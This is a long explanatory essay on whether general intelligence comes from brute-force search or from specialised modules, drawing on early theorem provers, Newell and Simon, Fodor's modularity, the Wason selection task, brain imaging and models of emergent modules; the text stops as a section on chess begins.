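# Brute-force search and specialised modules in minds and machines: the brain, chess programs, Cyc, neural networks and the route to general intelligence

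## Brute-force search, heuristics and modules: what the terms mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have been trying to build machines with it since the 1950s. Some think it comes from a single general-purpose method (a procedure that applies unchanged to many kinds of problem) run with a great deal of computation, while others think it comes from many specialised parts working together. Both sides have drawn evidence from the human brain, from chess programs, from Cyc (a hand-built store of common-sense statements that a program can reason from) and from neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots.

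Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, emphasised search early on and specialised modules later. Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* recounts that in 1961 Minsky listed five areas for AI research, four of which were search and ways of controlling it. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) argued that the brain's abilities come from "thousands of different, specialized sub-systems", and that researchers looking for a few unifying principles of thought should have taken biology as their model instead of physics. He made the same criticism of people who built neural networks with as little structure as possible and hoped that learning would supply the rest.

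Much of this dispute turns on two words, "search" and "module", which different people use for different things.

### Problem solving as search

Many problems have a starting state, a goal, and a set of moves that turn one state into another. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a state is an arrangement of the tiles, and a move slides one tile into the gap. In a logical proof, a state is the list of statements proved so far, and a move applies a rule of logic to add another. Solving such a problem means finding a sequence of moves from the start to the goal.

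Two numbers give a rough idea of how hard that is. The branching factor, b, is the number of moves available at each state, and the depth, d, is the number of moves in a solution. Each of the b first moves leads to b second moves, so there are b × b paths of two moves and b^d paths of d moves.

Brute-force search means trying large numbers of possibilities with little knowledge of which are promising. It works well for a problem with ten choices at each of eight steps, which has 10^8 (100 million) paths, because a computer that checks a million paths a second finishes in under two minutes. With sixteen steps there are 10^16 paths, and the same computer needs more than 300 years. This exponential growth in the number of paths is called the combinatorial explosion.

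A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which possibilities a search should try first or skip. If a heuristic rules out half of the ten choices at every step, the eight-step problem has 5^8 paths, or 390,625. That is 256 times fewer than before, because the choices are halved eight times and 2^8 is 256. Faster hardware is a poor substitute, because without the heuristic every extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a machine 256 times as fast can look only two or three steps further in the same time.

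Even with a heuristic that leaves only five choices per step, the number of paths grows exponentially. The sixteen-step version has about 153 billion paths, which would take the same computer 42 hours to check. A heuristic can also discard the right answer. If only one eight-step path leads to the goal, and the heuristic has an independent 90% chance of keeping the right move at each step, the whole path survives only about 43% of the time.

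### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum algorithm

The first clear case of a program built on heuristics is the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956. The program looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic, using methods like those psychologists had seen in people. Newell and Simon (1956) described it that July in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Logic Theory Machine*, which contrasted these methods with the "systematic algorithms ordinarily employed in computation".

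The program mostly worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, using a list of axioms and theorems already proved. If the target was B and the list held "A implies B", then A became the new target, because proving A would prove B. If the target was "A implies C" and the list held "A implies B", the new target was "B implies C". To prove "p implies p", for example, the program found "p implies (p or p)" on its list. That left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which was an axiom. Earlier in the same search, it had reached the bare statement "p" as a target, which can't be proved. A similarity test screened the list, so the program tried substitutions in only about a tenth of the theorems.

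In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. About half the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each extra step in the proof, as b^d predicts.

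Some of their smaller experiments show a trade-off between b and d. With all the earlier theorems on its list, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms it failed. With the axioms and one useful earlier theorem it succeeded, but the proof took three steps and fifteen minutes. Stored results shorten the path, but they also add moves to consider at every step. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes when the program had every earlier theorem, because it explored so many dead ends, and about 15 minutes when it had only the axioms and one well-chosen theorem.

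Newell and colleagues compared the Logic Theorist with the British Museum algorithm, which generates every possible proof in order until one happens to end in the right theorem. They called this kind of exhaustive search "brute force" and estimated that it would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the British Museum algorithm was a very weak baseline. The logician Hao Wang wrote a rival program in the summer of 1958. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang (1960) reported that it proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes on an IBM 704, with most of that time spent on input and output. It proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist.

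Wang's method hardly searches. It writes the theorem with an arrow, which means that if everything to the left is true, at least one thing to the right must be true. Then it finds the first logical connective ("not", "or" and so on) and applies the one rule that removes it. For Theorem 2.45 (if "P or Q" is false, then P is false), the program starts from "not (P or Q) → not P". Removing the first "not" moves "P or Q" to the right-hand side. Removing the other "not" moves P to the left, which gives "P → P or Q". Removing the "or" gives "P → P, Q". Now P is on both sides, so the theorem holds. The program never has to make a choice, and every step leaves something simpler, so it always finishes with a proof or a disproof. Some rules split one line into two, though, so long formulas can still take a lot of work. Wang wrote that it "seems hardly just" to argue for heuristics "by choosing a particularly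 inefficient algorithm".

Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, thinks that the two sides were largely arguing about different things. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to understand how people solve problems, while Wang wanted a machine that was good at proving theorems. But Davis also thinks that Newell, Shaw and Simon invited the criticism by giving the impression that the "absurd" British Museum algorithm was the only alternative to heuristics.

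Wang's success doesn't make heuristics unnecessary either. It depends on the fact that a mechanical procedure can settle every question in elementary logic. First-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" and is rich enough to express ordinary mathematical reasoning, has no such procedure. Resolution, the best general method of the 1960s for first-order logic, could easily produce thousands of statements without reaching a proof, so researchers went back to looking for good rules about what to try next.

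### Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon turned the lesson of the Logic Theorist into a general claim about intelligence. They described a problem as a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. According to their heuristic search hypothesis, a symbol system (a brain or a computer, in their view) solves problems by generating candidate structures and modifying them step by step until one passes the test. Since any real system has limited time and computing power, its intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

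The amount of search a system does is therefore no measure of its intelligence. Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could look for X by trying numbers, or one could subtract CX from both sides, subtract B, and divide by A − C, which takes three steps with no wrong turns. Newell and Simon still counted the second method as search, with a branching factor of one. This makes their hypothesis rather hard to refute, since almost any step-by-step procedure fits it. Their more substantive idea is that intelligence shows in how much search a system avoids.

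Describing the problem differently can avoid nearly all of the search. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and we want to know whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon admitted that this may only replace a search through arrangements with a search through descriptions of the problem, and that nobody knew much about how to search through descriptions.

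They called general techniques for steering a search "weak methods", because a system needs them only where it lacks the knowledge to go straight to the answer. They warned against relying on the brute force of computers to make up for that ignorance. In chess, for example, they judged brute force much less promising than it had once seemed. That forecast looked wrong by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the help of an enormous amount of search.

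### Three senses of "module"

In psychology, a module can be a mental system that runs automatically and can't draw on most of what the person knows, which is roughly how the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word. Evolutionary psychologists use it much more loosely, for a part of the mind that does a particular job. This is called functional specialisation, meaning that different parts of a system do different work, whether or not anyone designed them to. For engineers, a module is a component that somebody builds separately and then connects to the rest of the system.

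Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, concluded that a debate of about 40 years over whether the mind consists mostly of modules was largely a misunderstanding, caused by mixing up the two psychological senses of the word. Critics thought the claim was that the mind is full of Fodor's sealed-off systems, and found it absurd. Evolutionary psychologists meant that the mind has specialised functions, and couldn't see what else it might have. Pietraszewski and Wertz would drop the unqualified word. *From computers to cultivation*, a 2014 paper on how to rethink evolutionary psychology, also attributes many errors in the debate to confusing the two senses.

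The engineer's sense needs the same care, because parts built separately don't necessarily specialise. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with a small neural network split into two halves of 100 artificial neurons. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The obvious division of labour is for each half to identify its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

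They then varied the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction up to all 10,000, and measured specialisation in three ways. For one measure, they retrained a half's output to see how well it could name its own digit and how well it could name the other half's. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections were present. On the third, it stayed fairly low until the figure fell to around 11%. A network with about 18% of the connections still looks clearly divided on a wiring diagram, but its halves might hardly specialise at all.

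This is a toy network with a toy task, so the percentages won't carry over to brains or to large AI systems. But a follow-up paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), found the same general pattern in several other network designs. Specialisation appeared only when the environment had meaningfully separable features, and mostly when the network was short of resources. It also changed over time as information flowed between the parts.

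Specialisation can also arise in parts that start with no assigned role. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided layers of an image-recognition network into blocks of neurons and made the blocks compete, so that only the block that responded most strongly to each image stayed active. The training rewarded the network for choosing a block decisively on each image and for using all the blocks about equally over many images. Although the rule for choosing blocks did not use the images' labels, some blocks came to respond to dogs and others to vehicles, and related classes went to the same block about three times as often as chance would predict. Accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

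### Search and specialisation are separate questions

A system can search a lot or a little, with or without specialised parts, and all four combinations exist. These two properties are easy to confuse because people usually picture brute force as one simple procedure repeated a huge number of times, and a brain as a set of specialised parts that produce the answer immediately.

| | Specialised parts | No specialised parts |
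|---|---|---|
| **Much search** | HEARSAY, an early speech-understanding program | The British Museum algorithm |
| **Little search** | The human eye and ear | Solving AX + B = CX + D by rearranging it |

HEARSAY, the least familiar of these, ran separate searches for the sounds, words, grammar and meaning of what somebody had said, according to Newell and Simon. Each search posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard", where the others could use them to rule out possibilities. The program therefore searched a good deal, and its designers had built in its specialisation. The eye and ear also have specialised machinery, which processes many signals at once. Newell and Simon thought this partly explained why people could see and hear better than the machines of their day. The equation-solver belongs in the last cell, even though it is good for only one kind of problem, because a system counts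 as specialised here only if its parts do different things.

The table covers only the search a system does while working on a problem. A system that searches very little at that stage may still depend on a long earlier process of trial and error. The eye and ear are products of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A neural network may go through millions of small adjustments in training and then classify a new picture in a single pass.

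## The human mind: specialised brain regions and general reasoning

Hardly anyone disputes that the eye and ear are specialised. People disagree about whether reasoning, planning and understanding other people also depend on special-purpose parts, or on one general ability that works on anything.

### Fodor's modules

Jerry Fodor gave the question its modern form in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He divided the mind into input systems, which turn signals from the senses into a description of the world, and central systems, which determine what a person believes and does. He thought the input systems, including the one that parses language, were modules, but the central systems were not.

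The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025) explains the nine features of a module that Fodor listed. A module handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or sentences. It runs automatically, so an English speaker can't hear spoken English as mere noise. It takes half a second or less. Its output is fairly simple, so vision might deliver "dog" or "chair", but not "proton". We can't consciously access its intermediate steps. It has its own fixed circuitry in the brain, and damage to that circuitry has characteristic effects. It develops on much the same schedule in every child. The most important feature is information encapsulation, which means that a module can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. A system counts as a module if it has most of these features to a fair degree.

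The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. They still look unequal after you have measured them, because the knowledge that they are equal doesn't reach the visual system. A system that uses so little information can be very fast.

Fodor argued that central systems, which form beliefs, can't be modules. A juror who has to decide whether a witness is lying might need to know about train timetables, poor eyesight or the witness's marriage, and nobody can say in advance which will matter. How believable a story is also depends on how simple it is and how well it fits with everything else the juror believes. A central system therefore needs access to the whole of memory, so it isn't encapsulated as a module is. It also has a much harder search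 problem than a module, since the relevant facts could be anywhere in memory. Fodor thought such processes were bad subjects for computational models, and he expected neuroscientists to find no distinct brain circuitry for thought.

Critics have mostly attacked the other half of his theory, the claim that perception is encapsulated. When people see one flash and hear two beeps, they often report two flashes, so hearing can change what they see. People also fill in a missing speech sound according to the rest of the sentence. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", they hear "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange.

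Some of the other evidence is weaker than it seems. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one, which seemed to show that effort changes vision. The difference disappeared in a follow-up when the experimenters told people to judge only by how things looked. Fodor's account of perception is probably too strict, but no one has explained away the fact that the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal.

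### A mind made of evolved programs

Evolutionary psychologists applied the idea of modules to reasoning. The best-known version comes from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) argued that general-purpose reasoning methods are very weak, partly because they run into the combinatorial explosion. Our ancestors, however, faced the same few families of problems over and over, such as avoiding predators, finding food and choosing mates.

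A program for one of these families can use heuristics that are reliable there but wrong elsewhere. Evolution has already found these heuristics, so a person who inherits them needs to search much less. Cosmides and colleagues concluded that natural selection filled the mind with many such programs, but they did not deny that people also have general-purpose tools.

Even if specialised methods work better, it doesn't follow that the mind consists of specialised devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a related argument that thinking can be done in a reasonable time only if each part of the mind is cut off from most of what the mind knows. But a system can have access to a huge store of information without searching all of it, just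 as someone with a library card doesn't read every book. A good heuristic for what to look up would keep thinking fast enough without cutting off any part of the mind from the rest of its knowledge.

In 2024 the philosopher Jonathan Egeland rejected Pietraszewski and Wertz's view that the debate over modularity is a misunderstanding. He argued that most defenders of modularity believe both that parts of the mind have specialised functions and that each part deals with its own subject matter. Many of their opponents deny the second claim. If Egeland is right, experiments can provide evidence on the question. The most famous ones use a puzzle with four cards.

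### The Wason selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason designed the selection task in the 1960s to test whether people naturally look for evidence against a rule. Suppose the rule is "if a person is a biologist, then that person enjoys camping". Each of four cards represents a person, with their job on one side and whether they enjoy camping on the other. The visible sides read "biologist", "chemist", "enjoys camping" and "does not enjoy camping". Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to see whether anyone breaks the rule.

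Only a biologist who doesn't enjoy camping would break the rule "if someone is a biologist, then they enjoy camping", so the cards to check are "biologist" and "does not enjoy camping". Only 5–30% of people choose correctly with rules like this one. Familiar subject matter hardly helps, as people also do badly with "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice".

Cosmides thought that people would do much better if the rule described an exchange and breaking it meant cheating. Cooperation between unrelated individuals can evolve only if they can avoid cheaters, so natural selection should have produced a program for detecting them. In one of her stories, the men of a tribe may eat cassava root, a prized aphrodisiac, only if they have a tattoo on their face. The cards to turn over are those for the man eating cassava root and the man with no tattoo. With rules of this kind, 65–80% of people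 choose correctly, even though they have never heard of the rule before.

There are at least three rival explanations. The first to become popular was that people reason well about familiar things. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested this with unfamiliar exchanges such as the cassava rule and found that familiarity did not matter much. She also reversed the rule to "if you meet the requirement, then you get the benefit". The logically correct choices were then the person who met the requirement and the person who did not get the benefit. Most people still chose the possible cheaters, the person who took the benefit and the person who did not meet the requirement, so exchange rules don't simply make people more logical.

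The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general scheme for permissions, in which you must satisfy a condition before doing something. Cosmides and colleagues tested this with three versions of a tribal law about tying a piece of red volcanic rock around one's ankle. All three were permission rules, and each was given to 25 students. When the law applied to people going out at night, which students regard as a benefit, 80% answered correctly, compared with 52% when it applied to staying at home and 44% when it applied to taking out the garbage. Correct answers on the garbage rule rose to 72% when, in the story, garbage was dangerous and the rock gave protection. Cosmides and colleagues attributed this rise to a separate mental program for avoiding hazards.

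In another experiment, the rule was always that only children from a certain town could go to its excellent high school, but the reason the volunteers handling the paperwork might break it varied. When the volunteers were mothers who might cheat for their own children, 68% of people chose the right cards. The figure was 45% when they were angry volunteers who wanted to cause chaos, and 27% when they were absent-minded old ladies. A general scheme for permissions predicts no difference, since the rule and the violation are the same each time.

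These results count against the permission theory, though not all of them are strong. One comparison used a rule about signatures on sales receipts at the department store Sears and a similar rule about signatures on inventory forms. The scores were 72% and 48%, again with 25 people in each group. Cosmides and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 from a one-sided test, but the usual two-sided test gives about 0.08.

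A more serious problem is that people can do just as well when nobody is exchanging anything. Sperber and Girotto (2002) argued in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* that people barely reason in this task and instead pick whichever cards the wording and story make seem relevant. In one of their examples, a prince boasts that his country has no serious economic problems and that everyone of working age has a job. 70% of people chose the right cards, because the boast brings to mind the unemployed, who would refute it. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 is without a job, only 25% did.

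The same trick works on rules about what people must do. One rule required travellers to East Africa to be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62% of participants chose the cards that could reveal a violation. When the story said the rule had lapsed and asked whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, 15% chose those cards, and 71% chose the cards of people who might have obeyed.

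Cosmides, Tooby and their colleague Laurence Fiddick replied that a specialised system should override a more general one when both apply. On that view, relevance could explain the prince's boast while the cheater program explains the cassava rule. This is possible, but then we can no longer tell from a high score on an exchange rule which system produced it. The story about the cheating mothers has the same problem, because it also makes the cheaters relevant. Sperber and Girotto concluded that Cosmides's hypothesis had not yet been properly tested. The anthropologist Scott Atran, in *A cheater-detection module?*, also called the usual interpretation dubious.

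The card experiments rule out the idea that people apply one logical procedure to every subject, but they provide much less evidence about what people do instead. Sperber and Girotto's own explanation doesn't rely on general-purpose reasoning either, because they think judgements of relevance come from an evolved module for working out what other people mean.

### Specialised regions in the brain

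Brain imaging gives better evidence for specialisation than card puzzles do. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons. Researchers scan people during two tasks that differ in one respect and look for brain regions where the signal differs between the tasks.

The best-known specialised region is the fusiform face area, a small area on the underside of the brain that Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues identified in 1997. *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, from the same period, reports an independent test in which people watched a constantly changing display of common objects or meaningless shapes, with faces inserted into it. The faces activated areas on both sides of the brain when they appeared among shapes, but only one small region on the right when they appeared among objects. The objects had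 already engaged whatever responds to objects in general, so the remaining activity was a response to something particular about faces. The experimenters found no such region for flowers, which they used as a comparison.

In their review *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) concluded that face perception has a specialised network "not shared with many if any other cognitive functions". Other researchers consider that too strong. The paper *Are global and specific interindividual differences in cortical thickness ... associated with facets of cognitive abilities* notes that the face area also responds, to varying degrees, to other things, and describes the field's shift from studying single modules to studying networks. Two other regions regularly work with the face area, one further back in the brain and one in the temporal lobe. The face area therefore helps to recognise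 faces, but it may rely on other regions to do so and may also have other functions.

Abstract thought has specialised regions too, which Fodor didn't expect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence for several networks in the human brain and reports similar divisions inside language models. One brain network responds to language. Another, the theory of mind network, is active when people think about what somebody else believes, wants or feels. A third handles intuitive physics, such as judging whether a stack of blocks will fall. According to the Kanwisher Lab, regions for faces, places, bodies, speech, music, sentence meaning and other people's thoughts are in roughly the same place in virtually every normal person.

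The multiple-demand network, which lies mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, looks much more general. It becomes active in many kinds of difficult task, including arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. If the brain has anything like a general-purpose problem-solver, this network is the obvious candidate.

Specialised and general regions can be very close together. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca announced that speech was located in the left frontal lobe, and researchers have argued ever since about whether "Broca's area" is for language or for something broader, such as working memory or the control of attention. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found that both sides were right, because some parts of the area respond quite specifically to language and the parts around them belong to the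 general network.

They found this by analysing each person's brain separately. The exact borders differ from one person to the next, so averaging over many people blends neighbouring regions into one that seems to perform all their functions. Critics of brain modules often point out that most sizeable areas are active in many different tasks. One of their main examples is Broca's area, which also responds when people recognise or imagine actions. Some of this apparent reuse may come from treating two regions as one. Finding out how much would require similar analyses of individual brains, region by region.

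### What damage and stimulation add

Imaging shows that a region is active during a task, but the region might not be necessary for it. Brain damage gives better evidence of whether it is. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces while the rest of their vision stays largely intact, a condition called prosopagnosia. Others lose only colour vision or only the ability to see motion. Language can break down in equally specific ways. Some patients lose complex grammar, and others lose the ability to read.

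One such case isn't conclusive. A patient who can still recognise furniture but not faces may have damage to a general visual system, which would fail on faces first if they are harder to recognise. A second patient who can recognise faces but not furniture would rule out that explanation. Damage from strokes and accidents also rarely follows the borders of a region, so it is difficult to know exactly which tissue was responsible.

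There is much less evidence for specialised modules in reasoning than in perception. Cosmides and colleagues cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about social exchange while leaving reasoning about precautions intact, which would support two separate programs. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has objected that such patients have other social difficulties, so their problem might lie in understanding people generally rather than in reasoning about social exchange in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that there is little evidence of this kind for modules in high-level thought.

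Surgeons can test a brain region more precisely by stimulating it with a weak electric current while the patient performs a task. If the patient makes mistakes, the stimulated spot was contributing to the task. *Combining Electrostimulation With Fiber Tracking to Stratify the Inferior Fronto-Occipital Fasciculus* reports results from 83 patients tested on both reading other people's mental states and understanding the meaning of pictures. On the brain's surface, the surgeons found sites only for reading mental states in 35 patients, only for understanding pictures in 14, and for both in 16. They found neither in the other 18.

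This suggests that the two abilities depend on partly different tissue. But surgeons can stimulate only what the operation exposes, so a site they didn't find may have been out of reach. The results also varied a great deal between patients, which the tidy maps from imaging can obscure.

### Does specialised mean innate?

A brain region can do the same job in nearly every adult without having evolved for it. The clearest example is a patch of cortex on the left side, near the back and underside of the brain, that responds to written words in skilled readers. Cosmides herself argued that the ten thousand years since the start of agriculture are too short for much evolution of the mind, and writing is only about half that old. So the reading area must get its specialisation from learning.

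Learning doesn't explain why the reading area is in the same place in most readers, but the area's connections may partly explain it. *Neural basis of hierarchical visual form processing of Japanese Kanji characters* compared real Japanese characters with invented ones. The spot that responded most to real characters was linked to a left frontal region near Broca's area, while the spot for wholly artificial characters was not. In *The visual word form area*, Chen, Wassermann and colleagues (2019) found that the reading area belongs to both language and attention circuitry. A patch of visual cortex that already has good links to language regions is a sensible place for reading to develop, even if no gene has anything to do with reading.

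Almost everybody is an expert on faces, so the face area might be for telling apart similar members of any category a person knows very well. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists the evidence for this. The face area responds more selectively to cars in car experts, to birds in bird experts and to chess positions in chess players. It also responds more selectively to "greebles", artificial objects, in people who had never seen them before being trained to tell them apart.

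The expertise theory doesn't easily explain why newborns, who have had too little experience to be experts, already prefer to look at faces. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* suggests a compromise in which an evolutionarily old circuit below the cortex may direct a newborn's gaze towards faces, and looking at them then trains the cortex. The face area seems to respond to faces by about four months. *Effects of Early Neglect Experience on Recognition and Processing of Facial Expressions* takes a similar position, attributing face perception partly to an innate mechanism but mostly to visual learning that continues through adolescence.

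This compromise seems the most plausible reading, though the dispute is still open. If it is right, "innate or learned?" is a poor question about the face area, because evolution would have supplied a bias in what the infant looks at, which is far simpler than a program for recognising faces.

More striking evidence comes from brains with unusual inputs. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. A 2011 imaging study found that they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

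Surgeons sometimes remove an entire hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Han and colleagues note that people who have this operation early in life can develop close to normal cognitive abilities. Language normally sits mainly in the left hemisphere, but in some people it is on the right, with no apparent disadvantage. So a function doesn't depend on being in its usual location. But the good recovery alone doesn't show whether the functions still separate from one another inside the remaining hemisphere.

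### Modules that nobody specified

Modules may also form by themselves from simple physical rules during development, rather than being laid out individually by genes or shaped by experience. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) explains how this might happen for grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are.

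As an animal moves around, each grid cell fires at locations that form a regular triangular grid. The cells fall into a few groups. Cells in the same group have the same grid spacing, but the spacing jumps from one group to the next. This is puzzling because the cells' known properties change smoothly along the stretch of brain that contains them.

In the model, each neuron inhibits its neighbours, which produces a repeating pattern of active and inactive patches. The reach of the inhibition sets the spacing of the pattern. When Khona and colleagues made the reach grow smoothly from one end of the sheet to the other, the spacing did too, and no groups appeared. When they added a second, slightly broader interaction with the same reach everywhere, the pattern broke up into a few groups with sharp borders.

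They call the mechanism peak selection. The fixed interaction favours a limited set of spacings, the peaks, and the graded interaction determines which peak is strongest at each point. Along the sheet, one peak stays strongest for a long stretch, then another overtakes it and the spacing jumps. The groups are much larger than the reach of either interaction. When the simulated animal moves, each group updates its own pattern independently, even though the wiring is as continuous across the border as it is anywhere else.

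The model also predicts that the spacings of neighbouring groups will differ by ratios close to those of adjacent whole numbers, such as 3 to 2 or 4 to 3, which fits existing measurements better than earlier models' predictions did. In MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Khona added a prediction that biologists can test, which is that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where the spacing does.

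Grid cells have an unusually regular structure, and nobody has shown that the face area or the language network forms this way. Still, the model shows that sharp, reliable modules can form without a detailed genetic plan. *Bifurcation in space* (Wang, Jiang and Pereira-Obilinovic, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with a model of short-term memory, in which a cortex made of repeats of the same local circuit develops regions with different functions.

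In other models, learning networks have developed modules under several different conditions. Béna and Goodman's networks specialised mostly when connections were scarce. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that networks can form specialised groups of neurons without this anatomical limit, but only if the input varies in just a few independent ways. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, produced modules by training networks under a constraint based on the noisiness of real neurons. Their modular networks were also more robust and better at handling new combinations of familiar elements. Since modules can form in several ways, finding one in an adult brain gives little evidence of how it developed.

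### The cortex as a general learning machine

The strongest opponents of evolved modules hold that nearly all specialisation in the cortex is learned. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a widely read essay on the website Less Wrong, argues for this view. It criticises the evolved-modularity theory of Cosmides and Tooby, which had influenced the site's founding essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

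According to the essay, evolution supplies a learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and experience supplies the rest. The cortex has a similar layered structure almost everywhere, as one would expect if every part runs the same learning procedure and the differences come from the data. The rewired ferrets and the blind echolocators fit this explanation well.

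The essay also argues that the human genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram for the adult brain. Evolution can specify every connection in a worm with a few hundred neurons, but the human brain has around 100 trillion connections, and the human genome has only about 3 billion letters. That is more than 30,000 connections for each letter, and most of the genome serves other purposes. Most of the detail in the brain's wiring therefore has to come from somewhere else.

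The genome's limited size rules out innate wiring diagrams, but it doesn't rule out innate modules, because a short set of instructions can produce a complicated structure. In the grid-cell model, for example, sharply separated groups of cells arise from one smooth gradient and two kinds of local connection.

The regions for faces, language and thinking about other people's thoughts are in similar places in different people. This is also difficult to explain if any piece of cortex could learn anything, since one might then expect their locations to vary. A defender of that view can answer that inputs arrive in the same places in everyone and that people have broadly similar experiences. That probably explains some of the consistency, but it also implies that the innate wiring between regions determines much of the layout.

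The ferret experiment has limits too. The essay acknowledges that the rewired cortex didn't process visual signals as well as normal visual cortex, possibly because the surgery was crude. Auditory cortex may also have some built-in features that suit it to sound. Both areas process signals from a sense organ, so swapping them tells us more about sensory cortex than about the networks for reasoning.

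The essay accepts that some rewards, the brain's layout and a few circuits are innate. Like evolutionary psychology, it expects an adult brain to be full of specialised parts. The remaining disagreement is largely over how much of the necessary trial and error took place during evolution and how much takes place during a single life. The evidence from reading, echolocation and rewired cortex shows that learning can do far more than early evolutionary psychologists tended to assume. Newborns' interest in faces and the stable layout of the brain show that learning builds on some innate structure.

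### How the specialised regions work together

A brain with many specialised regions needs some way of getting each problem to the right one. Fodor thought this ruled out a mind made only of modules. Something has to recognise that a situation is, say, a social exchange before the module for social exchange can deal with it, and whatever does the recognising must be able to consider every kind of situation, which would make it a general-purpose system.

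The anthropologist Clark Barrett proposed a way round this that needs no central dispatcher. Perceptual systems could post their results in a shared workspace, and each specialised system could respond only to the results that fit it, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. HEARSAY's blackboard worked on the same principle, so the arrangement can work, at least in a machine.

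Combining results is harder. Planning a dinner party involves arithmetic, cooking times and knowing which guests dislike each other, all of which have to be combined into one plan. Carruthers has suggested that language combines them, because a sentence can mention anything. Brain evidence casts doubt on at least the simple form of this idea, since arithmetic and logic rely on the multiple-demand network, which is largely separate from the language network. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, combine the results, and compares them to a computer's central processor. That proposal is more speculative than the essay's claims about the cortex.

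People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. This correlation would be surprising if each test measured a separate module, but either a general mechanism or modules that share components could explain it. A person whose shared components work well would do well on all of the tests.

The multiple-demand network might direct the specialised regions and hold their intermediate results, or it might itself reason about unfamiliar problems. Either role would make it active in arithmetic, logic and computer code, so finding it active in another difficult task won't show which role it has.

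## Chess: human masters, Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct comparison than the brain does, because people and several very different machines have played it at a high level, and we can estimate how many positions each examines before moving. The estimates range from a few dozen to tens of billions.

### Shannon's two strategies

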